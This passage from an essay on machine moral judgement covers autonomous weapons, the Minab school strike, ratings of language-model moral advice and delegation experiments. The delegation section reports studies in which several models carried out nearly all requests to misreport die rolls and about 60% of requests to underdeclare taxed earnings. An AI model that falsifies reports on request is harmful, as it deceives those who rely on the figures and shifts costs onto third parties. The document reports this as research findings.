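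A delay can have the same effect as a refusal. A patient who waits six weeks for permission to start cancer treatment has lost time that later approval can't restore, and SB 1120 sensibly covers delays as well as denials. SB 947 has no equivalent provision for decisions that can have the same effect as a dismissal. If scheduling software cuts a waitress from 30 hours a week to four, she may have to resign, but it is debatable whether her employer has disciplined or dismissed her.

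The Amsterdam court avoided some of this difficulty because the test in European law is how seriously a decision affects someone. The court could therefore consider not only account closures but also Ola's use of fraud scores and earnings profiles to allocate rides, which can reduce a driver's income while he keeps his account. This test covers more of the decisions that matter, but it is harder to apply in advance. An employer knows when it has dismissed someone, but may not know when a change to its scheduling software has affected a worker seriously enough to require a person's judgement.

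## Weapons: responsibility and reasons for killing

Nobody can undo a wrongful killing, whereas a packer fired because of a faulty scanner might get her job back on appeal. Armed forces that use AI usually promise to keep people in charge of lethal force. Some philosophers go further and argue that it would be wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, even if the machine were very good at it.

### From supply convoys to human targets

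Much of what an army does is operational optimisation. Programs plan fuel deliveries, schedule repairs and steer aircraft. These programs can contain value weights. For example, a route-planning program may weigh a convoy's travel time against its drivers' risk of ambush. People can set such weights in advance, as they can with a carbon price.

Stopping incoming missiles is also mostly a technical job. The Phalanx gun on American warships can detect a missile by radar and fire without waiting for an order, since a sailor might not react in time. The case for allowing this is much like the case for the relays that protect a power grid. But a defensive system can kill people if it mistakes an aircraft for a missile. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The battery's crew had control over the decision to fire, but they believed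 they were under attack and had very little time, so they fired and killed both airmen.

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets, possibly including people, without further instruction. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports activists' claim that armed drones capable of this have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not widely.

Other programs propose targets or plans of attack for a person to approve. The best known is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield during the American war with Iran in 2026. Maven also identified which unit was best placed to strike a given target, and suggested the direction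 of attack and the munitions. Deciding that a building is a target is a moral decision, because the people inside may die. Once someone has decided to destroy it, choosing which unit will strike is an operational matter.

Maven has also been less accurate than human analysts at identifying objects. According to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times, it was correct about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the analysts, and its accuracy dropped below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Maven may have improved since then.

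### Sparrow's argument about responsibility

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the AI has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI does it.

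His premise is that an army can fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He argues that killing people when no one is answerable treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. Responsibility also matters in practice, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify a culprit.

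The programmers are an obvious candidate for blame. Sparrow would blame them if they had been negligent, but not if they had warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, because the army then takes on the risk. He also wouldn't blame them for choices the machine makes because of what it has learned since they programmed it, as that would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

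Armies usually prefer to hold the commander responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. They treat the weapon like artillery, where the officer who orders an attack accepts the risk that shells will land off target and is answerable if they do. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets. The commander's orders influence its choice but do not determine it, so the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame her.

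The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that blaming a machine makes sense only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires it to suffer in a way that could move us to pity, or to remorse if we had punished the wrong one. No existing or planned weapon is close to being able to suffer in this way. If one ever could, it would be a moral person and its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war.

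Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers. The adults who send a child into battle do not control what he does there, and the child does not understand enough to be blamed for it. Sparrow expects robots to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. An army that deploys them must either hold no one responsible for some deaths, which wrongs the victims, or punish an officer for something she could not control, which wrongs her. Sparrow concludes that armies should not deploy them.

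Having a person approve each attack would avoid this responsibility gap for a while, but Sparrow doubts that armies would keep the requirement. Combat is getting faster, an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator, and weapons that need approval will be at a disadvantage against weapons that do not. He adds that approval may not be enough if the person relies on a machine for information. A fighter pilot may fire because a computer has marked an approaching aircraft as hostile, and if the computer is wrong, it is unclear how far we can blame the pilot.

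### Taking responsibility in advance

The step about the commander is the most doubtful in Sparrow's argument. Suppose tests show that a weapon picks the wrong target once in every 200 attacks, and a commander orders 400 attacks with it. She can expect about two wrongful attacks but cannot tell which they will be. An artillery officer knows about as much about stray shells. If two wrongful attacks are too many, the commander is to blame for giving the order. Sparrow thinks this ignores the weapon's power to choose, but he admits that the nature of that power remains "somewhat mysterious". Blame seems to depend more on what the commander could foresee and prevent, and she could foresee about two wrongful attacks.

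This reply works less well if the weapon keeps learning, or is used somewhere very different from where engineers tested it, because the commander then does not know its error rate. But using a weapon with an unknown error rate is usually reckless, so someone is again to blame. That leaves failures that careful testing would not have revealed. Sparrow accepts that war always involves some accidents for which nobody is responsible, and objects only to weapons for which this is typical. His conclusion therefore depends partly on how often autonomous weapons would fail in unforeseeable ways, which is a question for engineers.

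Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible. They propose that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This largely answers the complaint that blaming the officer is unfair, since she agreed to it. But a general who has agreed to take the blame may be unable to tell a family why their son died, and Sparrow thinks the family is entitled to know why he died as well as who is responsible. Governments also rarely prosecute their own generals, so the general might risk very little by making the promise.

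The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers another option, punishing the machine itself. Destroying or retraining a weapon could prevent another killing, but the victims' families might reasonably see this as maintenance rather than justice.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument because of its assumptions about these weapons. One way to develop this objection is to deny that the weapon decides anything and attribute its every "choice" to the people who designed, tested and deployed it. This would close the responsibility gap in principle, but hundreds of people might each bear a small share of the blame, and a court might find no share large enough to convict anyone.

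### Killing for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for objections to autonomous weapons that better technology could not remove and that would not also rule out driverless cars.

The philosopher John Danaher sets out one argument made by opponents of autonomous weapons in *Should we stop killer robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015). They argue that a machine cannot exercise moral judgement, because programming a machine means giving it rules and people cannot reduce moral judgement to rules. If those who kill in war must be capable of moral judgement, then a machine should not be allowed to choose whom to kill.

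Purves and colleagues draw on philosophers such as John McDowell, who thought that however carefully someone wrote a moral code, applying it mechanically would sometimes seem wrong. The law of war, for example, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but no treaty specifies how many civilian deaths would be excessive when destroying a bridge. The answer might change if the army could destroy the bridge at night, when nobody is on it.

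Armies have nevertheless used numerical thresholds. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The threshold determined only which person decided whether to strike. According to press reports at the time, commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and the secretary approved them all.

Danaher objects that engineers can train a machine on examples instead of writing rules for it, and might one day copy a human brain. The first point has become much stronger since 2015. Nobody wrote out all the rules by which today's language models answer moral questions, yet they can discuss cases that were not in their training data. Katz and Zamir found some of these models too rigid about law and justice, but their finding is about particular models and instructions. Purves and colleagues could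 reply that moral judgement takes more than giving good answers, and may require consciousness or practical wisdom. However, their argument would then depend on a theory of mind at least as controversial as the ban it is meant to support.

In their other argument, Purves and colleagues grant that a machine might choose exactly the targets an ideal soldier would. They imagine a sociopath who joins an army. He kills only legitimate targets, but the moral reasons for sparing everyone else mean nothing to him, and he follows the rules as he would those of a game. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to war, and more so about an army that recruited thousands like him. Purves and colleagues explain this unease by the traditional requirement that soldiers fight with the right intention. If a machine cannot act for reasons at all, it does not kill for the right ones. If it can act for some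 reasons, it is still in the sociopath's position, because it cannot appreciate moral ones.

Purves and colleagues treat this objection as a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but one that other considerations, such as fewer mistakes, could outweigh. They also accept that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that an ordinary landmine does not, because only the smart mine would choose whom to kill. They would allow that the smart mine might still be better overall. But since the ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, it seems strange to count the smart mine's ability to choose as a reason against it at all.

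### Imperfect soldiers and accurate weapons

Soldiers sometimes kill out of fear, hatred or a desire to avenge a friend. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to soldiers who will only probably act for the right ones. On this view, people who prefer soldiers because of their reasons for killing are comparing the weapon with an ideal soldier. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also considers Purves and colleagues' argument unsound.

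There is evidence that soldiers fall well short of the ideal. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, fewer than half agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. According to *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin relies mainly on this research to assess soldiers' conduct. He argues that a robot need only behave better than the average soldier.

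However, replacing soldiers with machines would also remove the soldiers who disobey. At My Lai in 1968, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American troops and Vietnamese villagers and helped to stop a massacre. A machine would feel no hatred, but it would carry out a hateful order unless its designers had built it to refuse.

The case for a more accurate weapon does not depend on anyone's motives. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who attacks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a machine without moral judgement that attacks the wrong target only 5% of the time. The people the machine would spare have a very good reason to prefer it.

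It is far from clear that such a weapon exists. Maven's figures cast doubt on it, and a Ukrainian drone developer quoted by Air Force Times said that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because of camouflage.

As with bail, somebody also has to set a threshold. A program that fires only when it is at least 95% sure that someone is an enemy fighter will kill fewer civilians than one that fires at 80%, but it will let more fighters escape, and some of them will go on to kill people.

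Skerker, Purves and Jenkins criticise autonomous weapons, but in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* they acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much to a combatant whether a machine or a human kills him. A soldier in a barracks hit by a cruise missile, for example, never meets whoever launched it. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, accepts that there is an ethical case for autonomous targeting in some limited settings. Combat between submarines might be one, since civilians are rarely nearby. But he puts more weight on what respect for the enemy requires.

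### The rules in late 2026

The main American rule is a Pentagon directive issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies between weapons, and that a commander can exercise judgement by deciding when and where to activate one, so a person need not approve each target. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before the Pentagon develops or uses them. Some systems that protect bases and vehicles from sudden attack are exempt from this review, provided they target equipment and not people.

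Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the others. This is close to the rule that lets machines run equipment but requires people to judge people, and it has a similar difficulty, because a weapon that targets only tanks will also kill the people inside them.

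States have not agreed to negotiate such a treaty. In October 2026, 163 of them supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. The following month, parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva, and seven of them proposed talks on binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, any one of them could block the proposal. The conference ended on 21 November by giving government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The ordinary law of war still applies to these weapons.

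Some nuclear powers have been more willing to promise human control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of the actions that inform and carry out a decision to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements, and other countries have no good way to check compliance.

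Human control of a launch also depends on the information the person receives. In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He was right, but he needed a reason from outside the system to doubt it.

Suppliers can also limit how the military uses their AI. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, allow the military to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons, though he accepted that the weapons might one day be important for defence. Unlike the objections of Purves and colleagues,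 his would lapse if the models became reliable enough. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. A supplier's limits protect the public only modestly, because a government can look for another supplier.

Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* noted that the dispute gained attention after the strike on a school in Minab. But nobody has shown that an autonomous weapon chose the school, so there is no evidence that Anthropic's restriction on such weapons would have prevented the strike.

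### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, though counts vary. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime.

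By July, the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings (Associated Press, 2026). In October, the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November midterms (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

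The best-supported explanation is outdated target data. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images showed walls separating the two by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings in 2018. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as military.

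Commanders may also have had a warning. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon's systems had flagged some Iranian target records as out of date, and that senior commanders approved some of those targets anyway. Two of CNN's sources said commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

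The role of AI is much less certain. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to detect old or conflicting intelligence. This resembles automation bias, though the staff may have been trusting Maven with a task it was never meant to do. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Zee News found no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on the attack by itself, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. However, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the claim that Maven recommended the site. These accounts could all be true if Maven merely passed on the database's mistake.

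Accounts of Claude's part in the war also differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Neither account shows that Claude suggested the school.

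Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. His opinion is not a finding, but it is consistent with CNN's report. If he is right, the strike met the basic requirement that a person decide.

An officer who approves a target has to judge whether it is what the record describes, and whether destroying it is worth the expected harm to civilians. If the officer who approved the strike on Minab saw only the main record, he had no reason to weigh children's lives against a military advantage, because the record did not mention children. Someone with excellent moral judgement, acting for the right reasons, could have made the same decision from that record.

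Suppose 10 of the 1,000 targets on a list are out of date. Officers who read only the list will approve all 10, while those who compare each entry with a recent satellite image might catch eight. Human approval therefore protects civilians from bad data only if the person approving has another source of information and uses it. According to Semafor, it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images of the Minab site.

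Such checks take time and staff, and the Pentagon had reduced both. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven had helped to cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Former staff told ProPublica that the government had eliminated about 90% of the Pentagon's programme for reducing harm to civilians. No one from the programme's teams reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

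Minab is not a clear example of the responsibility gap Sparrow described. If commanders knew that records needed checking and approved the targets anyway, they are to blame in the ordinary way, and some of the blame may belong to whoever cut the staff. Requiring a person's approval at least means there is someone to question, but this does little for the children's families while the Pentagon keeps its findings secret.

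After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly already found some anomalies. They might protect civilians better than requiring a second officer to read the same record and sign off. But if CNN's sources are right, commanders had already disregarded warnings about old data, so new warnings may achieve little unless a flagged target stays off the list until someone has looked at the site again.

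## Moral advice and delegation: what language models and people do

Dispatch programs, liver scores and target lists involve moral choices in the course of some other task, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague for drinking at work wants only a moral judgement. No later event comparable to a missed court date will show whether the answer was right, so researchers have mostly tested moral advice by asking people what they think of it.

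### How people rate a model's moral advice

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, at first without knowing which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on qualities such as intelligence and trustworthiness, although they could often tell afterwards which ones were GPT-4's. The human evaluations came from university undergraduates, which is not a demanding comparison.

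In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) first found that people rated a GPT model's moral explanations above those of ordinary Americans. They then compared GPT-4o with an expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. They had 900 people rate his advice and GPT-4o's on 50 dilemmas from the column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, raters thought GPT-4o's advice was more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

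Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that GPT-4o may have seen some of Appiah's answers in training. They avoided the problem by using 20 Ethicist dilemmas that appeared after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one sample of Appiah's writing so that its advice would read like his. Their raters were 100 lay people, 69 business students and 17 experts in ethics, including pastors and a rabbi. Raters who saw one piece of advice at a time found the two sources about equally useful, while those who saw both preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts preferred it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them compared the two, so the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

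In a larger experiment with 642 people, one group read only the dilemmas, and 72.6% of their answers favoured asking a human expert over an AI. A second group read both pieces of advice with their sources marked and preferred the human's 53.2% of the time. A third group read the advice without the sources and preferred the human's 46.3% of the time. Meincke and colleagues conclude that the aversion to AI advice shrinks once people see how good it is. But part of the drop from 72.6% may be due to the groups answering different questions. The first group said whom they wanted to hear from, while the second said which text was more useful, and a person could find the chatbot's text more useful and still want to talk to a human. The second and third groups answered the same question, and the difference between them suggests that knowing the source reduced the preference for GPT-4's advice by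 about seven percentage points.

Models' moral judgements also have faults that a rater who reads a single polished answer would miss. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so rephrasing a question could reverse the advice. Suppose a man sees his sister's husband on a dating site and asks a model whether he should tell her. The model might say no, but it might also have said no if he had asked whether he should keep quiet.

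Answers can also vary when the wording stays the same. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* reports 100 runs of a standard test on 2023 versions of ChatGPT, some with GPT-3.5 and some with GPT-4. The test measures whether someone judges arguments by their quality, even when the arguments oppose their own view. GPT-4 averaged 29 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 11, so two GPT-4 runs could easily differ by ten points or more.

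Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which Matthew Grizzard and his team had two OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, predict how 940 people would rate 60 good, bad and neutral acts. The predictions correlated highly with people's average ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 cases. The models tended to predict harsher ratings for bad acts than people gave, and more favourable ratings for good and neutral acts.

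Correlation can hide such gaps because it only measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. If people rate three acts 3, 5 and 7, and a model rates them 1, 5 and 9, the correlation is perfect, but the model places the lowest-rated act twice as far below the middle as people do. This difference would matter a lot if someone used the model's ratings as value weights, for instance to set penalties.

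### Why a high rating is not a right answer

Grizzard's test measures how well a model predicts opinion, and that opinion could be mistaken. The ratings that Appiah lost also reflect opinions that could be mistaken. If four in five people wrongly think the man should tell his sister, an adviser who says he should will probably get good marks for correctness from most raters.

Raters may also respond to how an answer is written. A published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the models' apparent superiority to style. Giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's prose reduces this problem, but a fluent answer can still leave out the consideration that should decide the case, and a reader who had not thought of it would not notice the omission.

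As with MYCIN, a program's agreement with an expert is good evidence of competence only if the expert is right. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, such as a patient refusing treatment, she scored the possible responses on four duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She then said which response was right, and the program searched for a rule that would reproduce all her verdicts. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it would predict her verdicts.

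A more informative test would be to change the case and see what happens to the advice. The advice to the man should stay the same if he rewords his question. It should probably change if the dating profile turns out to be ten years old, or if his sister once said she would never want to know. Passing this test is necessary for moral competence but not sufficient, because an adviser could consistently care too little about women.

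Testers could also check whether the model applies its reasons consistently to other cases. If its reason for thinking the sister should know is that she is making plans based on false information, its answer about a friend who is about to join a failing business should either be the same or explain the difference. The strongest evidence would be a consideration that experts had overlooked and still accepted after spending a week looking for objections, since they could be quickly persuaded by a bad argument. Testers can run all of these tests without knowing the right answer in advance.

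Another reasonable test is whether a model behaves as its advice suggests. People rated GPT-4o's advice above Appiah's, and GPT-4o is also one of the models that researchers have asked to cheat.

### Delegation and dishonesty

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a task in which a participant sees ten die rolls and earns one cent for each point reported. The true total was 35 and the highest possible was 60, so a liar could gain at most 25 cents. In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report them.

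| Who reports | What a participant must do to cheat | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter a false number | About 95% |
| A program that follows rules | Write a rule such as "if the roll is 1, report 6" | About 75% |
| A program that learns from examples | Pick a set of examples containing false reports | About 50% |
| A program that pursues a goal | Turn a dial from "maximise accuracy" towards "maximise profit" | About 15% |

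In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did so whichever interface they had, and their honesty followed the same pattern as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. That self-image is hard to avoid when they write a rule that reports a 1 as a 6. If they move a dial towards profit instead, they never have to specify a lie, and they can tell themselves that the program worked out the details.

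The effect is probably real, but the gap between 95% and 15% may exaggerate it. The dial had seven settings and only "maximise accuracy" counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. Someone who stopped one notch short might also not have thought of this as cheating. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead of counting honest people, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

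The dial sets how much profit counts against truth, so it is a value weight. People instruct optimisers in much the same way. A manager at an insurer might readily set a target for the average stay but never tell a nurse to send a particular patient home early. Köbis and colleagues mention a rent-setting program, marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", that fixed prices unlawfully.

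This is a problem for the idea that people should set the aims and machines should carry them out. A person still makes the moral choice, but she may choose worse than if she had to carry it out herself. Schneier's version, in which people work out the rules, looks safer than one in which they only set a goal, since about 75% of participants were honest when they had to write rules. The interface could also show what a setting would do before anyone confirms it, for instance "your roll of 1 will become a 6". Köbis and colleagues want designers to avoid interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance, though they did not test this remedy.

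The participants kept the money they earned by cheating. An insurer or an employer is in a similar position, but a transplant committee gains nothing by counting five years of life instead of ten. Its members might still overlook whom a formula harms, but they would have less incentive to do so.

Delegating to other people can also let someone distance themselves from a selfish choice. The 2022 paper *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment in which people who had to delegate the division of some money tended to choose the human agents who would give away the least. In the paper's own study, however, groups had to contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a shared loss, and they cooperated more when artificial agents played for them. People who choose an agent in advance cannot lose their nerve or retaliate halfway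 through. Whether delegation makes people behave better or worse therefore seems to depend partly on what would tempt them if they acted for themselves.

In their later experiments, Köbis and colleagues had people write instructions in ordinary language, some for a human agent and some for a language model. About a quarter of the die-roll instructions asked for cheating, with no clear difference between those written for humans and those written for models, but the agents differed much more in how often they complied. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. In a second task, people had to declare earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, and the models complied with about 60% of such requests. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% across the two tasks, even though refusing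 cost them money.

GPT-4o wrote moral advice that people preferred to a philosopher's, but it also falsified die rolls almost every time someone asked it to. The experiment involved only a few cents, so it may not be a fair test of the model's conduct, and newer models may behave differently. But the result is a good reason not to infer how a model will act from how well it discusses ethics.

The researchers also added warnings to the instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity had little effect on most of the models. The most effective warning explicitly forbade misreporting the die roll and came at the end of the user's instructions. Human agents could refuse a request that nobody had foreseen, but whoever writes such a prohibition has to foresee the particular way people will want to cheat, much as the author of a benefits rule has to foresee every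 good excuse.

### Where the public draws the line

Much of the research on public attitudes builds on nine studies published in 2018 by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, which found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People disliked this even when the decisions turned out well, partly because they believed that machines cannot fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to giving advice made it more acceptable. Gray later co-authored the study comparing a language model's moral advice with Appiah's.

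Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about a much wider range of 100 uses and treatments of AI. Each person rated 12 of them from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable) and ticked which of five qualities applied to each. About 70 people rated each one. The table gives the average score for some of the uses, with the share of people who called each one risky or thought it reduced accountability.

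| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on the launch of nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94% | 64% |
| Criminal sentencing without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 62% |
| Flying passenger planes without pilots on board | 1.94 | 93% | 51% |
| Hiring without human review | 2.73 | 64% | 68% |
| Managing electricity and water systems | 3.51 | 81% | 49% |
| Determining eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 60% |
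| Predicting and preventing crimes | 4.00 | 63% | 27% |
| Monitoring employees' productivity | 4.56 | 16% | 32% |

Running the power grid scores no better than deciding who gets benefits, and both fall below the neutral point of 4. The difference of 0.08 is too small to mean anything with so few raters. People seem to have different worries about the two uses. Many more called the grid use risky, while more thought that automated benefits decisions reduced accountability. "Managing" the grid could mean anything from choosing power plants to choosing who loses power, so raters may have pictured a blackout where an engineer would picture routine dispatch.

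The risk of disaster seems to matter at least as much as whether the decision is about a person. Flying a plane scores almost as low as sentencing, even though it means running equipment, and respondents found monitoring employees mildly acceptable, even though it means judging people. The scores therefore do not fit the rule that machines may run equipment but must leave judgments about people to humans.

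The wording of the questions also affects the comparison. The sentencing and hiring questions ruled out human review, but the grid and benefits questions did not, so some respondents may have assumed that an official would check the benefits decisions. We therefore cannot determine from the survey how much of the gap between 1.85 and 3.59 is due to sentencing itself and how much to the lack of human review.

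Eriksson and colleagues found that five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability) predicted 91% of the variation in average acceptability. They tested this by predicting each use's score from a formula fitted to the other 99. Risk and benefit alone predicted about 70%, so people were apparently considering more than those two qualities. But the same people judged both the qualities and the acceptability, and someone who already dislikes a use may rate it badly on every quality. A stricter check removed most of this effect by averaging the perceptions of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it. The five qualities then predicted 47% of the variation, which is still substantial.

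In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) distinguish between moral decision-making, where a machine works out what the standards should be, and moral compliance, where it enforces standards that people have already set. They described a clothing company that wanted to keep forced labour out of its supply chain, and asked 302 Americans whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical results. On a scale from 0 (human) to 100 (AI), the average answer was 46.9 for compliance and 34.5 for decision-making.

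Both averages are below 50, so on this question people leaned towards the human even for compliance. The stronger evidence for AI comes from the other four studies, in which separate groups read about a company with either an AI or a human in charge of compliance. In one of them, people rated a bank 5.24 out of 7 on average with the AI and 4.21 with the human. They were more likely to suspect the human of ulterior motives, which is understandable, since the description mentioned that executives' pay depended on profits.

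An AI system has no financial incentive of its own, but the company that chooses and configures it may have one. Compliance and decision-making are also harder to separate in practice than in the study. Dutch officials who reclaimed a family's entire childcare benefit over a missing signature were enforcing a rule that others had set, and the moral question was whether to enforce it in that case.

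From April to July 2026, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of various everyday tasks they would hand to an AI agent, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it) (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). The averages were highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). People who trusted the agent more wanted to delegate more, and those who feared that their lives would become less fulfilling wanted to delegate less. About 62% of the sample viewed AI positively, so the general public would probably be more cautious.

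Wheeler and colleagues found that people want "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work while a person stays involved or makes the final decision. One participant wanted an agent to arrange appointments but to ask before confirming them. Participants asked for help or collaboration in about 66% of the written answers, and asked the agent to carry out the task itself in 48%. But they explicitly asked to review, approve or override what it did in fewer than 9%. Many people may assume that they will make the final decision, or may not think about it until something goes wrong. In either case, a designer who waited for users to ask for human review would seldom provide it.

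### What public opinion can justify

If someone does not want an AI agent to comfort her when she is upset, that is reason enough for it not to. Her preference counts for less when the decision concerns somebody else. Respondents were neutral on average about using AI to predict crimes, but most were probably not picturing themselves as the people it would single out.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* distinguishes whether a moral view is justified from whether it is legitimate to impose it. Surveys bear mainly on legitimacy. A public body that adopts a formula most people find unacceptable owes them an explanation, and may have to drop the formula if they remain unconvinced. Public opinion can also point to a real problem. After Robodebt, for example, people have good reason to worry about accountability. But a survey score, whether 1.85 or 6, does not show whether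 automated sentencing is right or wrong.

Opinion is also an unstable basis for a permanent line. In Eriksson and colleagues' survey, people with more experience of AI found its uses somewhat more acceptable. The link was modest, and may partly reflect that people who like AI use it more. Still, most respondents had little experience of most of the uses they rated. A law that reserves decisions for humans only because people currently dislike the alternative would lose its justification if they got used to it. An argument such as the need to contest a refusal before it takes effect would still justify the law if opinion changed.

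### Losing moral skill

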